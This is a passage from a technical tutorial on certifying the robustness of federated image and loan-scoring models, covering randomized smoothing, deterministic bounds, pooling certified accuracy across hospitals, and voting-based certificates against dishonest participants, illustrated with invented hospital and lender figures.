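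One method uses a smoothed network to choose the noise level σ from a short list and a second smoothed network to classify the image with that noise. Each network has a certified radius within which its output stays the same, and the smaller radius applies to the whole method. The two failure probabilities add up, so a total of 0.001 allows 0.0005 for each network. The method still gives a bound for each input. It takes about 60% more computing than ordinary smoothing, and on CIFAR-10 it certified 20% more photographs at a radius of 0.75 than earlier methods with variable noise. Some of those earlier methods stored regions around previous test images, so one patient's result could depend on which patients were tested before.

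The hospitals would also have to jointly train the network that chooses σ. To label its training data, they would need to try every listed σ on each training image, though Sun and colleagues found that 100 noisy copies per trial were enough. A simpler option is to let each hospital fix its own σ. Each hospital's certificates then hold for its own smoothed classifier, but if a patient changes hospitals, the two hospitals' classifiers may give different answers for the same X-ray.

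### Numbers and categories in one row

Gaussian noise can't be added to a column such as employment status, so smoothing a loan application also requires randomly replacing categories. Suppose the column has four possible values. In each noisy copy, the lender keeps the true value with 70% probability, switches to each of the other three with 10% probability, and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the numerical columns. The model approves 99% of the copies. If only the numerical columns can change, the certified radius is 2.33σ. If employment status can change as well, the method of Delattre and colleagues gives 1.74σ.

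The calculation ranks the noisy copies by how much more likely each becomes after the attack. If the applicant changes "employed" to "self-employed", the probability of copies that show "self-employed" rises from 10% to 70%, a factor of seven. Copies whose numbers lie in the direction of the numerical change also become more likely, and the two factors multiply. In the worst case, the 1% of copies that the model rejects are those with the largest product. In this example, a lender that certified numbers and categories separately would wrongly conclude that the approval holds when a new employment status is combined with a numerical change of 2σ.

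The lender repeats the calculation for every permitted change of category. With five categorical columns of four values each, there are 15 ways to change one column and 90 ways to change two. Each certificate covers a single application. Delattre and colleagues mostly used 10,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.01. The extra arithmetic took less than a second per case, so running the model takes up nearly all the computing time.

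### Cheaper certificates and what they give up

The safest way to save time is to stop sampling early, since most X-rays have clear votes and don't need 100,000 copies. But if an engineer recalculates an ordinary confidence bound after every batch and stops when the result is favourable, the bound will be wrong more often than its stated error rate allows. A confidence sequence avoids this because it holds at all stopping points at once, so the certificate is still a bound for each input. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, Voracek's method of this kind took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 photograph instead of 9.8, and certified 40.9% of photographs at a radius of 0.5, compared with 41.4% for the full sample.

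In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) replaced sampling at the time of use with a second network that predicts p from the clean image in one pass. To allow for the network's errors, they compared its predictions with sampled votes on held-out images and chose a margin that covers most of the overestimates. If the network predicts 0.99 and the margin is 0.03, the formula uses 0.96, which gives a radius of 0.44 when σ is 0.25. On four image collections, the share of images certified was within 0.84 percentage points of the share certified by sampling 10,000 copies. The method began to save computing overall after 50,000 to 100,000 images.

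This guarantee holds only on average, over images from the same population as the held-out ones. The main experiments allowed a failure rate of 25%, so the margin could be too small for as many as 250 of 1,000 patients, and all 250 might be at the same hospital. Park and colleagues allowed ordinary sampling the same 25% failure rate, but for that method the limit applies to each image separately. They also tested their own method at total failure rates down to 1%.

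The shortcut has a more serious weakness against deliberate attacks. The radius describes how the smoothed classifier would treat altered versions of a genuine X-ray, but in an attack the hospital receives the altered version and gets its answer from the second network, an ordinary network that an attacker can fool. The average guarantee doesn't apply to a deliberately altered image because it isn't a random draw from the patient population.

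Lin and colleagues approximate the network around each image by a linear function instead of using noisy copies. They calculate how noise would spread the network's outputs, then sample from a simpler distribution that resembles this spread. This takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 photograph. Their confidence bound accounts for sampling error but not for the difference between the simpler distribution and the votes on real noisy copies. They prove that this difference is small when the outputs vary little, but their certification algorithm does not correct for it.

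Their results suggest the difference can be very large. For networks trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, ordinary sampling found a provable majority for the correct answer on 8.4% of the photographs, while the approximation gave one on 85.4%. If both figures describe the same network, the approximation gives majorities that real noisy copies don't support. The linear approximation is accurate only for small noise, but at this σ the noise on a CIFAR-10 photograph has a total size of about 28. Until someone bounds the approximation's error, the radii are estimates, with no guarantee for a single input or on average.

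### Proofs without sampling

Deterministic methods have no failure probability. For a simple scoring formula, the proof needs only arithmetic. Suppose a lender's score is 0.8 times monthly income minus 1.5 times monthly expenses, both in thousands of euros, and it approves any score of at least 0.9. An applicant with an income of €3,000 and expenses of €600 scores 1.5. In the worst permitted case, the true income is 10% lower and the true expenses are €200 higher. The score is then 0.96, which is still above 0.9, so the approval is certified.

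Interval bounds extend this arithmetic to neural networks. The method starts with a range for each input, calculates the range of every unit in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. If the lowest possible score is still above the threshold, the approval is certain. Ranges also fit the lenders' claim better than a radius, because the claim limits each column separately. A radius large enough to include every permitted combination would also include many forbidden ones.

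The ranges grow because the method does not track how units depend on one another. Suppose two units pass on the same income, which lies between 2.7 and 3.0, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.3 to 0.3. These errors accumulate over many layers, so the method fails to certify inputs that are safe. Exact methods track the dependence, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of none that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the values that units pass on. In 2025, Sun and colleagues still described deterministic methods as hard to scale to large models.

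A third approach limits how much the network's output can change when its input changes. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change to its input. If the score for pneumonia leads by 1.2 and this lead has a Lipschitz constant of 2, the radius is 0.6. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid bound for the whole network, but the bound is often too loose to be useful. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of over 3,300, which shrinks the radius to 0.0004. Engineers therefore build Lipschitz networks, in which no layer can enlarge a change, although these networks can represent fewer functions.

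Federated averaging preserves a limit on how much a layer can stretch its input. If no hospital's version of the layer stretches any input by more than a factor of 1, neither does a weighted average of those versions. The server can confirm this from the final parameters, without any patient data. Interval bounds don't carry over, so the engineers must recalculate them for the averaged model. In both cases, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets the same result apart from rounding, whereas smoothing gives slightly different radii on each run.

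Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with the strongest deterministic method on small photographs. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii, even when both methods used the same small network. Smoothing is therefore the practical choice for the X-ray classifier, but a loan model with a few dozen columns is often small enough for a deterministic proof.

### When each party holds different columns

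So far, each silo has held complete records of different people. In vertical federated learning, the silos hold different columns on the same people. A bank might hold a customer's repayment records, a phone company her bills and a retailer her purchases. To make a prediction, according to *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, each party turns its own columns into a list of numbers, called a partial representation, for every customer. Each party sends in its lists, and a joint model combines them.

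Ordinary smoothing has two drawbacks in this setting. If each party's list has 64 numbers of four bytes each, certifying one customer with 100,000 noisy copies requires every party to send 25.6 megabytes. The certificate also covers only changes within a certain radius, but a dishonest party can replace its whole list with numbers of any size.

In *CoPur* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues use the overlap between the parties' data to repair altered lists. They train an autoencoder on honest data. This network compresses the combined lists and then reconstructs them, and in doing so learns which values normally occur together. When new lists arrive, the server searches for a combination that the autoencoder can reproduce and that differs from the received lists for as few parties as possible. This search is too hard to carry out exactly, so the server instead minimises the sum of the distances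 to each party's list.

In the simplest case, three parties report the same person's monthly income. Two send 3.0 and a dishonest one sends 9.0. The value with the smallest total distance to all three is 3.0, and it would stay 3.0 even if the third party had sent a million. If only one party knows the income, comparing its list with the others cannot reveal a lie about it.

Liu and colleagues prove that the repair is exact if two conditions hold. First, the autoencoder must reproduce the customer's true lists perfectly. Second, for any two different combinations it can produce, the honest parties' lists must differ by more in total than the dishonest parties' lists do. At best, when all the parties hold the same information, the repair tolerates any dishonest minority. It can also fill in an offline party's list.

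If the autoencoder is only approximately right, the repaired lists are within some distance of the autoencoder's output for the true lists. The server can then add ordinary smoothing to the joint model. If that distance is at most 0.4 and the smoothed model has a radius of 0.58 around the repaired lists, the attack does not change the prediction.

The proof depends on conditions that a lender would struggle to verify. The autoencoder must fit the particular customer, and nobody can tell from the received lists whether it does. The theorems concern the best solution to the search, but the program uses gradient descent, which can settle on a worse one. The proof also assumes that training was free of attacks. Liu and colleagues consider this reasonable when one owner runs all the devices, but they expect a malicious party in a vertical federation to attack the training as well. They tested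 the method on sensor data and images, not on financial records.

*VFLIP* (2024), a later defence, also identifies and purifies suspicious contributions, but to protect against backdoors. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) still describes the robustness of joint predictions as little studied.

A lender can get a simpler certificate by restricting the joint model. Suppose each party sends only one score, the server limits it to the range −1 to 1, and the lender approves any customer whose scores add up to more than 0. A customer with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 has a total of 2.1. Even if one party lied and its honest score was −1, the total would be at least 0.2, so the approval is certified against any single dishonest party. A first-time borrower with scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.9 has a total of 1.0. If any one score were −1, the total would be 0 or less, so the lender would approve this customer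 but could not certify the approval.

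## Combining results from separate test sets into one figure

Each of the twelve hospitals has certified the shared classifier on 100 of its own X-rays. Each hospital sends the server one number, the classifier's certified accuracy on those X-rays at a radius of 0.5. In the invented results below, hospitals 10 and 12 are the two with portable machines.

| Hospital | Labelled images held | Certified, out of 100 test images |
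|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 84 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 88 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 82 |
| 4 | 24,000 | 86 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 80 |
| 6 | 16,000 | 85 |
| 7 | 14,000 | 78 |
| 8 | 12,000 | 83 |
| 9 | 9,000 | 81 |
| 10 | 7,000 | 61 |
| 11 | 5,000 | 76 |
| 12 | 3,000 | 52 |

The federation wants one figure for the patients on whom doctors will use the classifier. The simplest rule weights each hospital's share cᵢ by its number of test images nᵢ:

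c = (n₁/n)·c₁ + (n₂/n)·c₂ + … + (n₁₂/n)·c₁₂

This adds up the certified images and divides by the total n, so if the hospitals report truthfully, it gives exactly the certified accuracy on the pooled test images, no matter how much the hospitals differ. Here the result is 936 out of 1,200, or 78%.

Weighting the twelve hospitals equally gives the figure for a population in which each hospital supplies one patient in twelve. Hospital 1 probably treats far more patients than hospital 12. If the number of labelled images reflects how many patients each hospital sees, weighting by that number gives the figure for the hospitals' actual patients, which is 82.6%.

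### Matching the target's disease rate

Which weights to use is less obvious when the classifier will serve a population that isn't a known mixture of the hospitals' patients, such as the patients of a new clinic. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *FedCert*, choose the weights so that the hospitals' class proportions, once weighted, add up to those of the target population.

Suppose hospitals A and B each have 200 test images. At A, 10% of the images show pneumonia and the certified accuracy is 80%. At B, 50% show pneumonia and the certified accuracy is 60%. Weighting the two accuracies by test set size gives 70%. That figure describes a population in which 30% have pneumonia, but the rate in the target population is 20%.

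In FedCert, each hospital first certifies the model on its own images and sends the server its certified accuracy and its class proportions. The server then merges hospitals with small test sets, starting with the smallest, until each group has at least 50 images. It combines the results within a group by size weighting and treats the group as one hospital. Next, it looks for weights αᵢ, each between 0 and 1 and adding up to 1, that minimise the distance

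‖p(target) − (α₁·p₁ + α₂·p₂ + …)‖

where pᵢ lists the class proportions at hospital i. For A and B the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, because 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%. Finally, the server applies the same weights to the certified accuracies: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75%. In the full procedure, it repeats the search on 1,000 random selections of ten participants and keeps the selection with the closest match.

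The method works if the classifier certifies the same share of each class at both hospitals. Here those shares must be 85% of clear images and 35% of pneumonias to give the reported overall shares of 80% at A and 60% at B. At a pneumonia rate of 20%, the overall share would be 75%.

The server has to know the target's class proportions. Nguyen and colleagues consider this reasonable because classes are often equally common. But most patients don't have pneumonia, so a clinic would have to take the pneumonia rate from its own records.

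If no weights match exactly, the error in the estimate depends on the remaining gap. Suppose 60% of the target's patients have pneumonia. The server gets closest by giving B all the weight, which yields an estimate of 60%, but the true figure is 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 35% = 55%. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most δ × Q. Here δ is the distance between the two sets of class proportions, √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.141, and Q measures how much the certified accuracies of the classes differ from their average, √(0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.354. The product is 0.05, which equals the five-point error in this example. The server can calculate δ, but it needs the accuracy for each class to calculate Q.

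With twelve hospitals and two classes, the opposite problem is more likely, because many sets of weights match equally well. Some of them put all the weight on two hospitals and waste the other ten test sets. Listo Zec, Breitholtz and Johansson (2024), in *Overcoming label shift with target-aware federated learning*, use the same matching to combine model updates during training, and they add a penalty for such concentration. Among the matching weights, a small penalty selects those with the largest effective sample size,

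1 / (α₁²/n₁ + α₂²/n₂ + …)

The effective sample size is the number of cases from the target that would give an equally precise estimate. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the 400 images at A and B combined give an estimate only as precise as 320 images from the target would. The same adjustment would also be appropriate for certified accuracies.

Hospitals could avoid the search for weights by reporting a certified count for each class. The server would calculate the certified share of all clear images and of all pneumonias, then combine the two shares in the target's class proportions. *HE-OFT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning models in a federation, weights counts of correct predictions by class in a similar way, though without certified radii. A random test set may contain few or no cases of a rare class. At the hospital where 3% of images show pneumonia, a random test set of 100 contains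 three pneumonias on average and has a 5% chance of containing none. Participants in *HE-OFT* therefore set aside at least one test case from every class they hold before drawing the rest at random.

### When the same disease looks different

All these calculations assume that cases of one class look alike at every hospital, so that only the proportions differ. Scanners can break this assumption. Suppose A has fixed scanners and B has portable ones, and the classifier does worse on B's images in both classes:

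| Hospital | Pneumonia rate | Clear images certified | Pneumonias certified | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fixed scanners | 10% | 82% | 62% | 80% |
| B, portable scanners | 50% | 70% | 50% | 60% |

The reported figures are the same as before, so the server again estimates 75%. For a clinic with a pneumonia rate of 20%, the true certified accuracy is 78% with fixed scanners like A's and 66% with portable ones like B's. The server can't detect the difference from two reports. A third hospital with the same pneumonia rate could expose the problem if it reported 66% instead of about 75%.

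The result of the matching is therefore an estimate, not a lower bound, even though the certificates for individual images are valid. It depends on an assumption about classes unless the target has three patients from A for every one from B.

For lenders, the classes are repaid loans and defaulted loans. If a recession doubles the default rate, new weights can match that rate, but using them means assuming that people who default after losing their jobs in the recession resemble earlier defaulters.

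### Errors on photographs

Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They used Dirichlet and Pareto probability distributions to divide 50,000 photographs unevenly among 100 participants, each of which kept a fifth of its share for testing. They compared the estimates with the certified accuracy on 10,000 separate photographs. The table gives the root mean square error over radii from 0 to 1, in percentage points.

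| Network | Photographs | Split | Size weighting | FedCert without grouping | FedCert with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | Dirichlet | 6.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | Pareto | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | Dirichlet | 5.6 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | Pareto | 5.2 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | Dirichlet | 10.9 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
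| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | Pareto | 6.2 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100 | Dirichlet | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100 | Pareto | 6.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Grouping gave the smallest error in all eight settings. However, when the participants' data were more alike, it raised the error from 3.0 to 7.9 points in one case, compared with 13.4 for size weighting. The error also depended on the training algorithm. With FedProx, which keeps local models close to the shared one, even the grouped estimate was off by 9.6 points.

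A closer match in class proportions did not always improve the estimate. Trying more random selections should only bring the proportions closer to the target's, yet the error without grouping rose from 2.6 points with 1,000 selections to 8.1 with 2,000, then fell to 2.1 with 3,000. This is probably because the server picks the best-matching selection regardless of how few test images support it.

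The errors for size weighting are surprisingly large. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of every class, so if the participants divided up all 50,000 photographs, their pooled test sets should have had nearly the same mix of classes as the target. With about 10,000 test images, size weighting should then have come within a point or two, but in one setting it was off by 15.2 points. Either the pooled mix was very different from the target's, or something else caused the errors. Hospitals therefore can't count on an improvement of the same size. They also can't learn from these experiments how much a different scanner matters, because all the photographs of a class came from the same collection.

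### Allowing for small test sets

Even if a hospital's own patients are the target, its test images are only a sample of them. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error that is valid for any population. If q is the accepted chance of error, the true share is at least the observed share minus

√(ln(1/q) / 2n)

With 200 test images and q at 5%, the margin is 8.7 percentage points, so hospital A can claim a certified accuracy of at least 71.3% among its patients. The margin is 12.2 points with 100 images and 3.5 points with 1,200, and reducing it to 2 points requires 3,745. An exact calculation for counts gives A a tighter lower bound of about 75%.

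For a weighted figure, the effective sample size replaces n. The estimate of 75% for A and B then has a margin of 6.8 points, provided the hospitals fix the weights before seeing the results. The lower bound of 68.2% holds for a population with three patients from A for every one from B. For any other population with a pneumonia rate of 20%, the bound still depends on the assumption that the classes look alike.

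In these formulas, n should be the number of patients, not the number of images. *Artificial Intelligence and Anatomical Variation*, a review of medical image analysis, warns that ignoring repeated observations of the same patient can make confidence intervals too narrow. In *Automated YOLO-Based Cephalometric Landmark Detection for ANB-Based Skeletal Classification*, a study of skull X-rays, 130 comparisons between software and experts came from 11 patients. Hoeffding's margin is 11 percentage points for 130 independent cases and 37 percentage points for 11 cases.

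Researchers often omit the margin of error. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined all 221 image segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, a medical imaging conference, and found confidence intervals in only one. The US Food and Drug Administration, however, requires companies to include them in applications for AI devices, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026).

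Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, calculate a true bound across participants. They worked with language models that answer from retrieved documents, and they bound the share of accepted answers that contain unsupported claims. Their method allows for sampling error, for noise that protects privacy, and for a difference between the mix of participants in the tests and a declared mix in use. The last allowance is

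η = ½ × (|w₁ − v₁| + |w₂ − v₂| + …) + (w₁·γ₁ + w₂·γ₂ + …)

where wₖ is participant k's share of the declared population and vₖ its share of the test cases. The limit γₖ is the largest amount by which the probability of any event may differ between the participant's future cases and its tested ones.

The same allowance would work for certified accuracy without any assumption about classes, but it can greatly lower the accuracy that can be claimed. If A and B have equal test sets and the declared mix is three to one, the first part of η is 0.25. The pooled figure of 70% then supports a claim of only 45%, before any margin for sampling. Hospitals can reduce this part to zero by drawing their test images in the declared proportions. For the second part, they need independent evidence of how much their patients may change.

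Akter and colleagues' bounds never failed in their trials, but many were too loose to be useful. They never certified that at most 10% of accepted answers were unsupported. They could certify a limit of 20% on one collection of questions, where they succeeded in all 200 trials without privacy noise, but never on the other collection. When they added privacy noise to ordinary certificates without widening the margins, those certificates' bounds failed in 146 to 198 of 200 trials.

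### The mean, the worst hospital and the full list

A mean of 78% hides the 52% at hospital 12, and weighting by patients hides it even more. Similarly, when Zenk, Baid and colleagues tested tumour-outlining software at 32 institutions, it performed well on average, but the worst cases revealed failures on particular kinds of data (*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, 2025).

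If the federation reports only the worst hospital, readers can't tell how well the other eleven do. The lowest of twelve results also depends partly on chance. If the true certified accuracy were 78% everywhere, the lowest result from twelve samples of 100 would still be about 71% on average. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a result as low as 52%, so the portable machines are worth investigating. To state a lower bound for every hospital at once with 95% confidence, the hospitals can divide the 5% chance of error by twelve, which widens the margin from 12.2 to 16.6 points and lowers hospital 12's bound to 35%.

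*Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (2026) reports the average for the worst-performing quarter of participants beside the overall average. In the example, the worst three hospitals have a mean of 63%. This figure depends less on one unlucky sample than the lowest single result does, but it doesn't show that hospital 11, at 76%, is close to the overall mean.

The full list of participants' results shows all of this. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) uses their spread to derive bounds for institutions that took no part. But the list can still hide a failure within a hospital. If only three of a hospital's 100 test images show pneumonia, the hospital can report that 84% of its images were certified even if none of those three were. A separate count for each class would reveal this.

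### What the reports give away

If results are listed by hospital name, an attacker can see where the classifier is easiest to mislead. Class proportions are sensitive too, since they reveal a hospital's mix of patients or a lender's default rate. Listo Zec and colleagues suggest sharing them only with a neutral party that runs the server.

The server may be able to estimate the proportions even if nobody reports them. In *Whispers of Data* (2025), the inferred proportions nearly matched the true ones on handwritten digits and a face dataset. The estimates in *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) were more accurate than a uniform guess on every dataset reported. Listo Zec and colleagues think participants would probably see such inference as a breach of trust.

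The server needs only totals to calculate a mean, so the hospitals can send their counts through secure aggregation. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (2022) uses this approach for accuracy and related measures. However, the server can't determine the worst hospital's figure from a total. *HE-OFT* keeps each participant's accuracies encrypted while the server calculates with them, but finding a minimum requires comparisons, which take more computation under encryption than the method's other steps.

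Totals can also reveal individual results. *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025) warns that secure aggregation alone doesn't make a calculation's output private. Suppose the federation reports 936 of 1,200 test examples certified, hospital 12 leaves, and the others report 884 of 1,100 for the same model. Anyone can subtract the two and learn that hospital 12 had 52 of 100 certified.

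Random noise can prevent this. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record or one silo can change the distribution of a procedure's output. To hide a single patient at a common setting of this limit, the server adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 images to the total of 936. This changes the percentage by about 0.1 points. Hiding a whole hospital's result takes a hundred times as much noise, because its count can be anything from 0 to 100. The published mean would then typically be off by about 12 points.

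## Certifying against dishonest institutions by voting

Robust averaging rules reduce a dishonest hospital's influence on the shared model by ignoring extreme values. Krum keeps only the update closest to the others. The median rule takes the middle value of each model parameter, and the trimmed mean drops each parameter's highest and lowest values before averaging the rest.

### Why a robust average certifies no answer

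Suppose eleven honest hospitals return the values 0.20, 0.21 and so on up to 0.30 for one parameter, and the twelfth returns 50. With equal weights, the plain average is 4.4. The median and the trimmed mean that drops one value at each end are both 0.255. If the twelfth hospital returns −50 instead, both are 0.245. Whatever the twelfth hospital sends, both stay between 0.245 and 0.255.

This limit applies to each parameter, but the model's answer depends on all of them together. A simple model might multiply the brightness of each of the 50,176 pixels by a weight and add up the results. If the average brightness is 0.5 and the dishonest hospital lowers every weight by 0.005, the score falls by 125. The answer then changes for any X-ray that scored less than 125 above the threshold. The next round starts from the altered model, so the damage can build up. Hospitals with different scanners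 also return more widely spread values, which lets an attacker shift each parameter further.

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that robust rules can limit how far attackers move the parameters but can't guarantee that any single prediction stays the same. Attackers who know the rule can exploit this. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) broke 13 defences, including Krum, with one to four malicious participants out of 20. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) studied models that learn by trial and reward. Its attack changes the direction of the combined update instead of increasing its size, and defeated a specialised rule that had withstood earlier attacks.

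### One group, one vote

Certifying by voting doesn't require knowing how a model's parameters affect its answers. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) proposed training many models on different groups of participants and taking the majority label. FLCert added a version in which each participant belongs to only one group. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) had already used separate groups for pooled data, assigning each record to only one of several models.

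The hospitals divide into groups, and each group trains its own model by any federated method, without receiving updates from the others. When an X-ray arrives, every group's model gives a label, and the label with the most votes wins. At worst, a dishonest hospital controls its own group's model completely, but it has no influence on the other groups' models.

Suppose that with honest training, label y wins with n(y) votes and the runner-up z has n(z). If m hospitals are dishonest, they can affect at most m groups. In the worst case, each of these groups switches from y to z, so y loses m votes and z gains m. Label y still wins if n(y) − m is greater than n(z) + m.

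If the two are equal, a tie rule decides. Breaking ties at random would spoil the guarantee, so FLCert always chooses the label that comes first in a fixed list. The largest number of dishonest hospitals that the answer provably tolerates is

m* = (n(y) − n(z) − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if z comes before y in the list and 0 otherwise. If several runners-up have equal votes, z is the one that comes first. The calculation only counts votes, so it has no failure probability.

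The hospitals can apply this formula to finished models without knowing whether anyone cheated. If at most m hospitals were dishonest, at most m groups voted differently than they would have if every hospital had been honest. A large enough lead therefore guarantees that honest training would have given the same answer.

### The count for twelve hospitals

The hospitals might list pneumonia first, so that a tie counts as pneumonia and the patient is examined further. Suppose each hospital trains its own model and the vote is 10 to 2 for pneumonia. Four dishonest hospitals could reduce this to 6 to 6, but the result would still be pneumonia, so the answer tolerates four. A vote of 10 to 2 for "no pneumonia" tolerates only three, because a fourth could create a tie and change the result to pneumonia.

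With larger groups, there are fewer votes. The table shows how many dishonest hospitals a unanimous vote tolerates.

| Groups | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| 12 single hospitals | 6 | 5 |
| 6 groups of two | 3 | 2 |
| 5 groups of two or three | 2 | 2 |
| 4 groups of three | 2 | 1 |
| 3 groups of four | 1 | 1 |
| 2 groups of six | 1 | 0 |
| 1 group of twelve | 0 | 0 |

With two labels, an odd number of groups can't tie, so both labels get the same protection. Three groups of four hospitals protect a unanimous "no pneumonia" vote as well as four groups of three do, and each model is trained on data from more hospitals. However, if one honest model disagrees, the vote among three groups is 2 to 1, and a single dishonest hospital could reverse it.

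Lenders may need a number instead of a label, such as a borrower's probability of default. Fang and colleagues combine numerical outputs with a geometric median, which for a single number is the ordinary median. They prove that if there are fewer attackers than half the number of groups, the attackers can move the result only by a limited amount. Suppose five groups of lenders estimate the probability at 2%, 3%, 3.5%, 4% and 6%. The median is 3.5%, and one dishonest lender can move it no lower than 3% and no higher than 4%. If the lenders approve anyone below 5%, the approval is certified against one dishonest lender but not against two, who could raise the median to 6%.

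### Training every possible group

In the 2021 method, groups are random and may overlap. Twelve hospitals can form 220 groups of three, which is few enough to train a model for every group. Each hospital belongs to 55 of them.

Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k participants from n. If m participants are dishonest, the share of groups without any of them is C(n − m, k) / C(n, k). In the worst case, every other group switches from y to z. If p(y) and p(z) are the two labels' shares of the vote, y therefore still wins when

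p(y) − p(z) > 2 − 2 × C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

One dishonest hospital leaves 165 of the 220 groups untouched, so the gap between the vote shares must exceed 0.50. With two labels, this takes a vote of at least 166 to 54. Two dishonest hospitals leave 120 groups untouched, which raises the required gap to 0.91, or a vote of at least 211 to 9. Three leave 84, so the gap would have to exceed 1.24. Since a gap can't be larger than 1, groups of three can never tolerate three dishonest hospitals. Voting among models trained on each of the 66 pairs of hospitals can tolerate three, but only with a vote of at least 64 to 2.

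If every possible group trains a model, the result no longer depends on which hospitals are grouped together, but this takes 55 times as many training runs as four separate groups. If a run takes a day and four groups train at a time, the hospitals need 55 days. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) offers a compromise for pooled data, in which each part of the data goes to a fixed number of overlapping groups. Twelve hospitals could similarly form twelve groups of three, with each hospital in three of them. One dishonest hospital could then change at most three of the twelve votes.

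Larger federations can't train a model on every group, since a hundred participants can form about 17 trillion groups of ten. The engineers instead train models on a random sample of groups and calculate a confidence bound on the winning label's share of the votes, as in randomized smoothing. A useful bound requires many models. With 20 models for CIFAR-10, Cao and colleagues couldn't certify any photograph against even one malicious participant. They divided a failure probability of 0.001 among all the test photographs. For 10,000 photographs, even a unanimous vote of 20 models gives a lower bound of only 45%, which doesn't prove a majority.

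The same problem arose with 15 sampled groups in their smallest federation, which consisted of 30 people whose smartphones recorded their movements. When they sampled 500 groups of two instead, they could certify some predictions against up to eight malicious participants. But 30 people can form only 435 pairs, so training a model on every pair would have taken fewer runs and removed the failure probability.

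### Why the formula can't promise more

Cao and colleagues prove that their condition for random groups is tight if one assumes nothing about the training algorithm. For any number of malicious participants above what the condition allows, they construct an algorithm that fits the known limits on the vote shares but lets the attackers change the winner or force a tie. Their theorem doesn't cover separate groups, but a similar argument works there. If a dishonest hospital can dictate its group's answer, then m* + 1 such hospitals can overturn the vote when each is in a different group that voted for the winner.

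Real training may be less fragile. In a group of three that uses the median, one dishonest hospital might be unable to change the group's answer for a particular X-ray. To count that group as safe, the hospitals would need a proof about its predictions, which robust averaging doesn't provide. Cao and colleagues leave using such knowledge about the algorithm to future work.

### Results with a thousand participants

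In the main FLCert experiment, 1,000 participants shared MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and formed 500 separate groups. When the digits were spread evenly, the certified accuracy was 81% against 100 malicious participants. For each certified digit, the correct label therefore led by at least 200 of the 500 votes. When participants held different mixtures of digits, the certified accuracy was at most 74%. A single malicious participant reduced the certified accuracy to zero both for a single averaged model and for CRFL, a certificate based on adding noise to the model.

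A hundred participants in a thousand is a slightly larger share than one hospital in twelve, but handwritten digits are easy to learn. Two participants together held only about 120 training images, which was enough for a useful vote, whereas 120 X-rays would be far too few. The task also made a large difference when Levine and Feizi split pooled data. They certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted training images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10.

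### The price of small groups

Four groups of three could divide the X-rays fairly evenly:

| Group | Hospitals | Labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 11, 12 | 68,000 |
| B | 2, 9, 10 | 56,000 |
| C | 3, 7, 8 | 56,000 |
| D | 4, 5, 6 | 60,000 |

Each model learns from about a quarter of the images. Hospitals 10 and 12 use portable machines, so most of the bedside images go to the models of groups A and B. If the models of groups C and D misread a bedside X-ray, the vote is at best 2 to 2, and the certificate tolerates no dishonest hospital.

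Putting each hospital in its own group lets the vote tolerate the most dishonest hospitals, but the hospitals no longer train a model together. They share only finished models, or answers from them. Hospital 12's model learns from 3,000 images, yet its vote counts as much as that of hospital 1's model, which learns from 60,000. In FLCert's experiments, using more groups also let the vote tolerate more malicious participants but made it less accurate when everyone was honest.

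Small groups also weaken secure aggregation. In a group of three, two hospitals that share their updates with each other can subtract them from the sum and recover the third hospital's update.

### Mixing different hospitals in each group

When there are few participants and their data differ greatly, the choice of groups can matter a lot. Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CARVY-FL* with 100 participants who each had data for only two of the ten digits. In their method, every participant trains the same starting model for one pass over its data and sends the resulting change to the server. The server sorts similar changes into clusters, then forms each group by taking one participant from each cluster, so that every group has varied data.

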